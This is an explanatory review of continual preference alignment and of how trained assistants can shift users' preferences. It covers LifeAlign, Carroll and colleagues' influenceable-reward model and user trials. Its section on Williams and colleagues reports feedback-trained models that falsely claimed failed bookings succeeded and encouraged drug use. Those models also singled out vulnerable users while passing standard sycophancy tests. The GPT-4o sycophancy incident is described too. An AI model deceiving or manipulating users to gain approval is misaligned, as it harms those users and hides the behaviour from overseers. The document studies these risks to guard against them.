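The model mostly kept the objectives it had learned strongly, but lost between a third and two-thirds of its gains on those it had learned weakly. Instruction following and honesty reinforced each other, probably because the same answers tended to be better on both. These results come from one model and one random seed, and they concern how the model ranks existing answers rather than what it writes.

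The averages did not show all of the damage. When harmlessness was added after helpfulness in the first dataset, 39% of the helpfulness pairs improved even though the average got worse, and the largest losses were on the pairs where the model's confidence had been highest. In the second dataset, accuracy fell by 10 points while the average gap between preferred and rejected answers doubled, which can happen when a few pairs have very large gaps.

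Bhandari and colleagues found almost no sign that forgetting happens because the new objective pushes the weights in the opposite direction from the old one. The training steps for the two objectives were nearly at right angles in all eight cases, including those with heavy forgetting. The researchers suggest that the model may instead drift because it no longer sees examples of the earlier objective.

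### Reducing the loss

If missing examples are the problem, replay is the natural remedy. The developer keeps some of the old preference data and mixes it into the new training. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, compared replay with other methods by training a 7-billion-parameter model on six preference tasks in a row. They measured backward transfer, which is the score on each earlier task at the end minus the score just after learning it, averaged over those tasks. Scores combined word overlap with a language model's ratings:

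| Method | Backward transfer | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| Train on each task in turn | −13.4 | 22.3 |
| Same, with replay | −4.5 | 32.2 |
| L2P, which learns separate prompts | +1.9 | 18.8 |
| LifeAlign | +0.9 | 37.7 |
| Train on all six tasks together | – | 38.0 |

L2P forgot nothing but had the lowest final score, apparently because it learned little. A developer should therefore look at both columns.

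In addition to replay, LifeAlign multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by (1 − p)², where p is the model's current probability of ranking the pair correctly. A pair at 50% keeps a quarter of its loss and one at 90% keeps only 1%, so training concentrates on pairs the model still gets wrong. After each task, LifeAlign also filters the change in the adapter's weights, discarding the weakest parts as noise and then halving whatever overlaps with the changes from earlier tasks.

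In tests that left out one component at a time, the filter reduced forgetting more than the modified loss did. It's not clear why. If new changes are usually at right angles to old ones, as Bhandari and colleagues found, the filter has little overlap to halve, and its benefit may come from discarding the weakest parts. But the two groups used different models and data, so LifeAlign's changes may have overlapped more.

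*Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes the general approach as a loss on the new preferences plus a penalty, weighted by λ, for moving away from the earlier model, with an optional term for replaying remembered preferences. A larger λ protects old objectives but slows the learning of new ones. It also protects objectives the developer wanted to replace, so the developer should first remove any superseded preferences from the replay data. Replay also creates a privacy risk because the developer has to keep the old data, possibly including users' own comparisons.

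### A procedure for adding an objective

A developer could combine these methods as follows:

1. Check that the objective is new. If existing scores already predict which answers people consider well sourced, a change of weights is enough. If only one user wants it, try a sentence in that user's profile before training anything.
2. Build a way to score it. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a language model one objective, a grading rubric and example answers in increasing order of quality. People should score a sample too, since a judge may reward the appearance of sourcing, such as links that don't support the claim.
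3. Record the current results before changing anything. This requires a separate set of test pairs for each old objective, some general ability tests, and comparisons from users with different preferences. With 1,000 pairs, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 3 points.
4. Decide in advance how much each old objective may fall. Safety and accuracy should have fixed minimums rather than weights that another objective can outvote.
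5. Use the cheapest method that works, beginning with an instruction in the prompt. If the model needs training, mix in examples of the old objectives. Start with a low weight and raise it in steps.
6. Repeat every test from step 3 and read the results one by one. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines forgetting as the drop in a model's average score on general ability tests. If three scores go from 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 to 0.82, 0.71 and 0.51, the average falls by only 0.02 while one ability has lost 0.09.
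7. Ask users to compare answers from the old and new systems, and check the results for people whose preferences conflict with the new objective. Users who want brevity may lose the most from sourcing.
8. Keep the previous adapter or model, so that a loss discovered later can be undone by switching back.

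## When the assistant influences what the user wants

Updating a profile makes sense when preferences change for reasons outside the assistant, such as a new job. But the assistant's own answers can also change what a user wants. Someone who gets agreeable answers for a year may come to dislike criticism. A system trained to satisfy users can therefore raise its score by shifting their preferences towards what it already gives, as well as by meeting the preferences they have. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) traces a formal version of the problem to 2022 work on recommender systems, which can gain an incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

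### A model of changing rewards

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the usual mathematical model of decision-making, the Markov decision process. In the usual model, a system sees the state of the world s, takes an action a, and receives a reward from a function that never changes. The extended model adds θ, the person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge an action. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and an action can change both the world and the person:

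P(next s, next θ | s, θ, a).

The same action can now have a different score under each θ. Adding θ to the state would not determine which θ to use when scoring each action.

In one of their examples, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his original views. His two possible selves score the assistant's actions as follows:

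| Action | Score from the original Bob | Score from Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time of each action. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Always showing conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, because Bob objects only once, so the best policy is to convert him. Over two steps, converting him earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20, so a system that plans only two steps ahead would not convert him.

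Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person can change only once and can't change back. If the changed person would give a higher average reward in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will always change them.

### Whose judgment should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ mainly in which of a person's preferences judge each action:

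| Notion | Preferences that count | Best policy for Bob over three steps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those held at each moment | Convert him | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | Those held at the end | Convert him | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | Those held at the start | Leave him alone | Locks in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have developed without the system | Leave him alone | Gives up on helping people improve on that path |
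| Constrained real-time | Those held at each moment, with any influence on them forbidden | Leave him alone | May forbid nearly everything useful |
| Myopic | Those held now, ignoring later steps | Leave him alone | Misses delayed harm |
| Privileged | One set that someone has declared correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have, each of which must find the system no worse than inaction | Leave him alone | Often permits only inaction |

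Judging by initial preferences protects Bob only if he still holds his original views at the start. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the best policy by this standard is to keep him one, even if he later begins to doubt. The standard can also lead the assistant to cause unwanted change. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

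Systems that plan only one step ahead have a different problem. They select clickbait because it gets more attention now, even though it leaves readers disillusioned later. A system that plans further ahead may avoid it. Changing how far ahead a system plans can therefore remove one kind of influence and introduce another.

The strictest notions also rule out change that most people would welcome. A tutor or a therapy chatbot is supposed to influence its users, but ParetoUD blocks an action if even one possible future self objects to it, even if every other self would be grateful.

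A better formula might not solve this. Carroll and colleagues describe a second case with the same scores as Bob's. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she is energized, she wants the nudges, including on days when she's tired. Many people who object to converting Bob would accept nudging Diana, but no rule that uses only the scores can treat the two cases differently. A developer needs other information, such as whether the assistant was honest and whether the person would approve of being influenced this way. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly express such approval.

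These notions correspond roughly to choices that developers of personalized assistants already make. A developer who fits a personal reward once and then optimizes it is judging everything by the user's initial preferences. One who keeps refitting the reward and optimizes it over months of use is closer to the real-time version. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to judging by final preferences, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

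*Constructive Alignment* (2026) extends this argument, claiming that checking whether a system satisfies expressed preferences cannot show whether it respects people or gains their compliance by shaping what they want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), quoted in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describe alignment as "regulating how AI systems influence the evolution of human preferences". On this view, developers must decide which ways of changing what a person wants are acceptable, as they must to distinguish Bob's case from Diana's.

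### What models learn from user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use when users wanted encouragement, and it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. When users were unsure about a harmful action, it left out the drawbacks, which made them more likely to go ahead.

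In those experiments every user rewarded the bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then simulated therapy-like conversations in which only some users were vulnerable. Even when only 2% were, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while behaving properly with everyone else. It recognized them from background information suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. A user profile in a real product could contain the same clues.

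Harm to so few people is easy to miss. A reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none from the vulnerable 2%. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). Mixing safety data into training helped little. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

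The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they call the setup with undecided users unrealistic. The results therefore show what this kind of training can teach a model, but not how often models in products learn such behaviour. In most tests, the model also went along with users' existing wishes instead of creating new ones.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

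Tests before the release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead. It has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when user tests are positive. OpenAI said in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

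Users' approval can be a poor training signal, even when they are discussing a real conflict in their lives. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed such a conflict with a sycophantic model trusted it more, rated its answers higher and were more likely to say they would return than people who talked to a less sycophantic one. They were also less willing to repair the conflict. Training on those ratings would reinforce the sycophancy.

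### Whether use changes what people want

Three longer trials tested whether talking to an assistant changes what people want from it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, analysed 981 people who were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after, participants said whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, to talk about personal issues:

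| Assigned topics | Would choose an AI, before | After | Would choose a human, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Willingness to choose an AI rose about 13 points more in the personal group than in the non-personal group, and willingness to choose a human fell about 9 points more. The analysis covers only 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and the groups differed at the start, although the statistical tests adjust for those differences. The results also reflect what people said they would do, not whom they actually turned to.

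Some of the change may be reasonable learning. In shorter experiments by the same researchers, people rated an AI's emotional support higher after five minutes of talking to one, even if they had asked for a human. Someone who finds an assistant more helpful than expected has good reason to use it more. But they could also confide less in friends as a result, and the trial can't show whether they would later regret that.

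Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to an assistant every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. Yet at the end of the month, users of the warm versions had a wish for AI companionship that was about 6 points stronger. Ratings from a first conversation, which developers often train on, therefore overstate how much people will like a warm assistant later.

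In that trial, personalizing the model by giving it access to past chats didn't make it more engaging, likeable or helpful, though users saw it as slightly more like a friend. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *Tailored to you*, in which 992 people sought relationship advice on five consecutive days. Participants felt closer to the assistant and found it more useful as the days passed, whether or not it was personalized.

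The rate at which people revealed personal details grew faster when their assistant remembered earlier sessions. People became less comfortable asking others for advice if their assistant had memory or no personalization, but not if it used a profile from a survey. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking to an assistant with memory feels more like talking to a person, so it may replace human advice more easily. That doesn't explain why comfort also fell without personalization, and the study had no comparison group without an assistant.

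None of these trials trained the assistant on its participants' reactions, so they measured the influence of assistants that had no incentive to change these particular people. Williams and colleagues studied that incentive with simulated people. The risk is plausible, but no one has measured how much a personalized assistant would change real users if its developer kept training it on their approval.

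### Present wishes and considered preferences

Hannah Rose Kirk and three co-authors set out the ethical arguments for and against personalization in a 2024 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The benefits they list include more useful answers, greater autonomy and better service for people who are neglected when models follow average preferences. The risks include dependence, loss of privacy, reinforced biases and, for society, polarization. They propose that governments set restrictions that apply to everyone, companies add their own, and users personalize the model within those limits.

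Within those bounds, an assistant still has to decide what to do when a user's wishes conflict over time. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

The case for following Alice's present wish is that she is an adult, will live with the result, and may simply have changed her mind. If the assistant overrules her, it is claiming to know her interests better than she does. The case for following her earlier wish is that she made it after thinking about her health and expected to be tempted. If the latest request always wins, she can't use the assistant to help her keep a resolution.

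Some philosophers would have the assistant follow what Alice would want if she were fully informed and calm. Nobody can observe that, so in practice the assistant would follow a developer's guess. Developers could instead use something easier to measure, by asking users about an answer again a week later, when the immediate pleasure or annoyance has passed.

Present wishes are a sensible default for things like tone and length, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. Considered preferences deserve more weight when the stakes are high, when the user set a rule in advance, or when the assistant may have caused the new wish. In Alice's case, the assistant could remind her of the rule and then do as she asks, unless she had also asked for a waiting period.

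### Limits that users can't change

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their models should behave. Both companies let users adjust much of this behavior, including how blunt the model is, but users cannot change some rules. In October 2025, OpenAI added a rule to its Model Spec against language that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, and gave it the highest level of authority, so neither users nor companies that build on the model can override it.

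The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 says that companies using the model can't direct it to psychologically manipulate users against the users' own interests. It accepts users relying on the model in ways they would endorse on reflection, as when someone asks for working code and doesn't want to learn to program.

Such documents describe the behavior a company intends, but training can produce different behavior. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update.

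### Safeguards and their costs

To find out whether an assistant is changing its users, a developer has to measure preferences outside its influence. One way is to give a randomly chosen group a version without personalization and ask everyone the same neutral questions over time. If the share of users who prefer agreeable answers rises from 40% to 55% with personalization but only to 45% without it, personalization accounts for about 10 points of the rise. Measuring the effect of the assistant as a whole would require a group that doesn't use it.

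The comparison group may get worse answers in the meantime, and detecting small shifts requires large groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 25% and 30%, a developer needs about 1,250 people in each group. The developer should also look separately at people who may be vulnerable, which means collecting sensitive information about them.

A second safeguard is to stop rewarding preference shifts that the assistant caused. The developer can score answers with a reward model fitted before the assistant had much chance to influence the user, or with one fitted to the comparison group. Scored by Bob's original preferences, three steps of conspiracy theories would get −300 instead of 100. But if the standard never changed, the assistant would keep recommending steakhouses to a new vegetarian. The developer could accept changes that users state themselves or that follow an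 outside event, and be more cautious about changes inferred only from reactions to the assistant's own answers. This can still fail, because once the assistant has changed Bob's preferences, he would sincerely ask for more conspiracy theories.

A simpler approach is to give thumbs-up ratings little weight in training, or to replace some of them with ratings collected later. This leaves less feedback, since many users won't answer a question about last week's conversation, and the feedback arrives more slowly.

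Users should also be able to reset what the assistant has learned about them. A full reset loses useful information, so it helps to let them clear inferred tastes while keeping facts such as allergies. But deleting a profile doesn't undo shifts in the user's own preferences, so the user may express the same ones again and the system will relearn them. Occasionally showing an unpersonalized answer next to the usual one would at least let users see the alternative before they decide what to keep.
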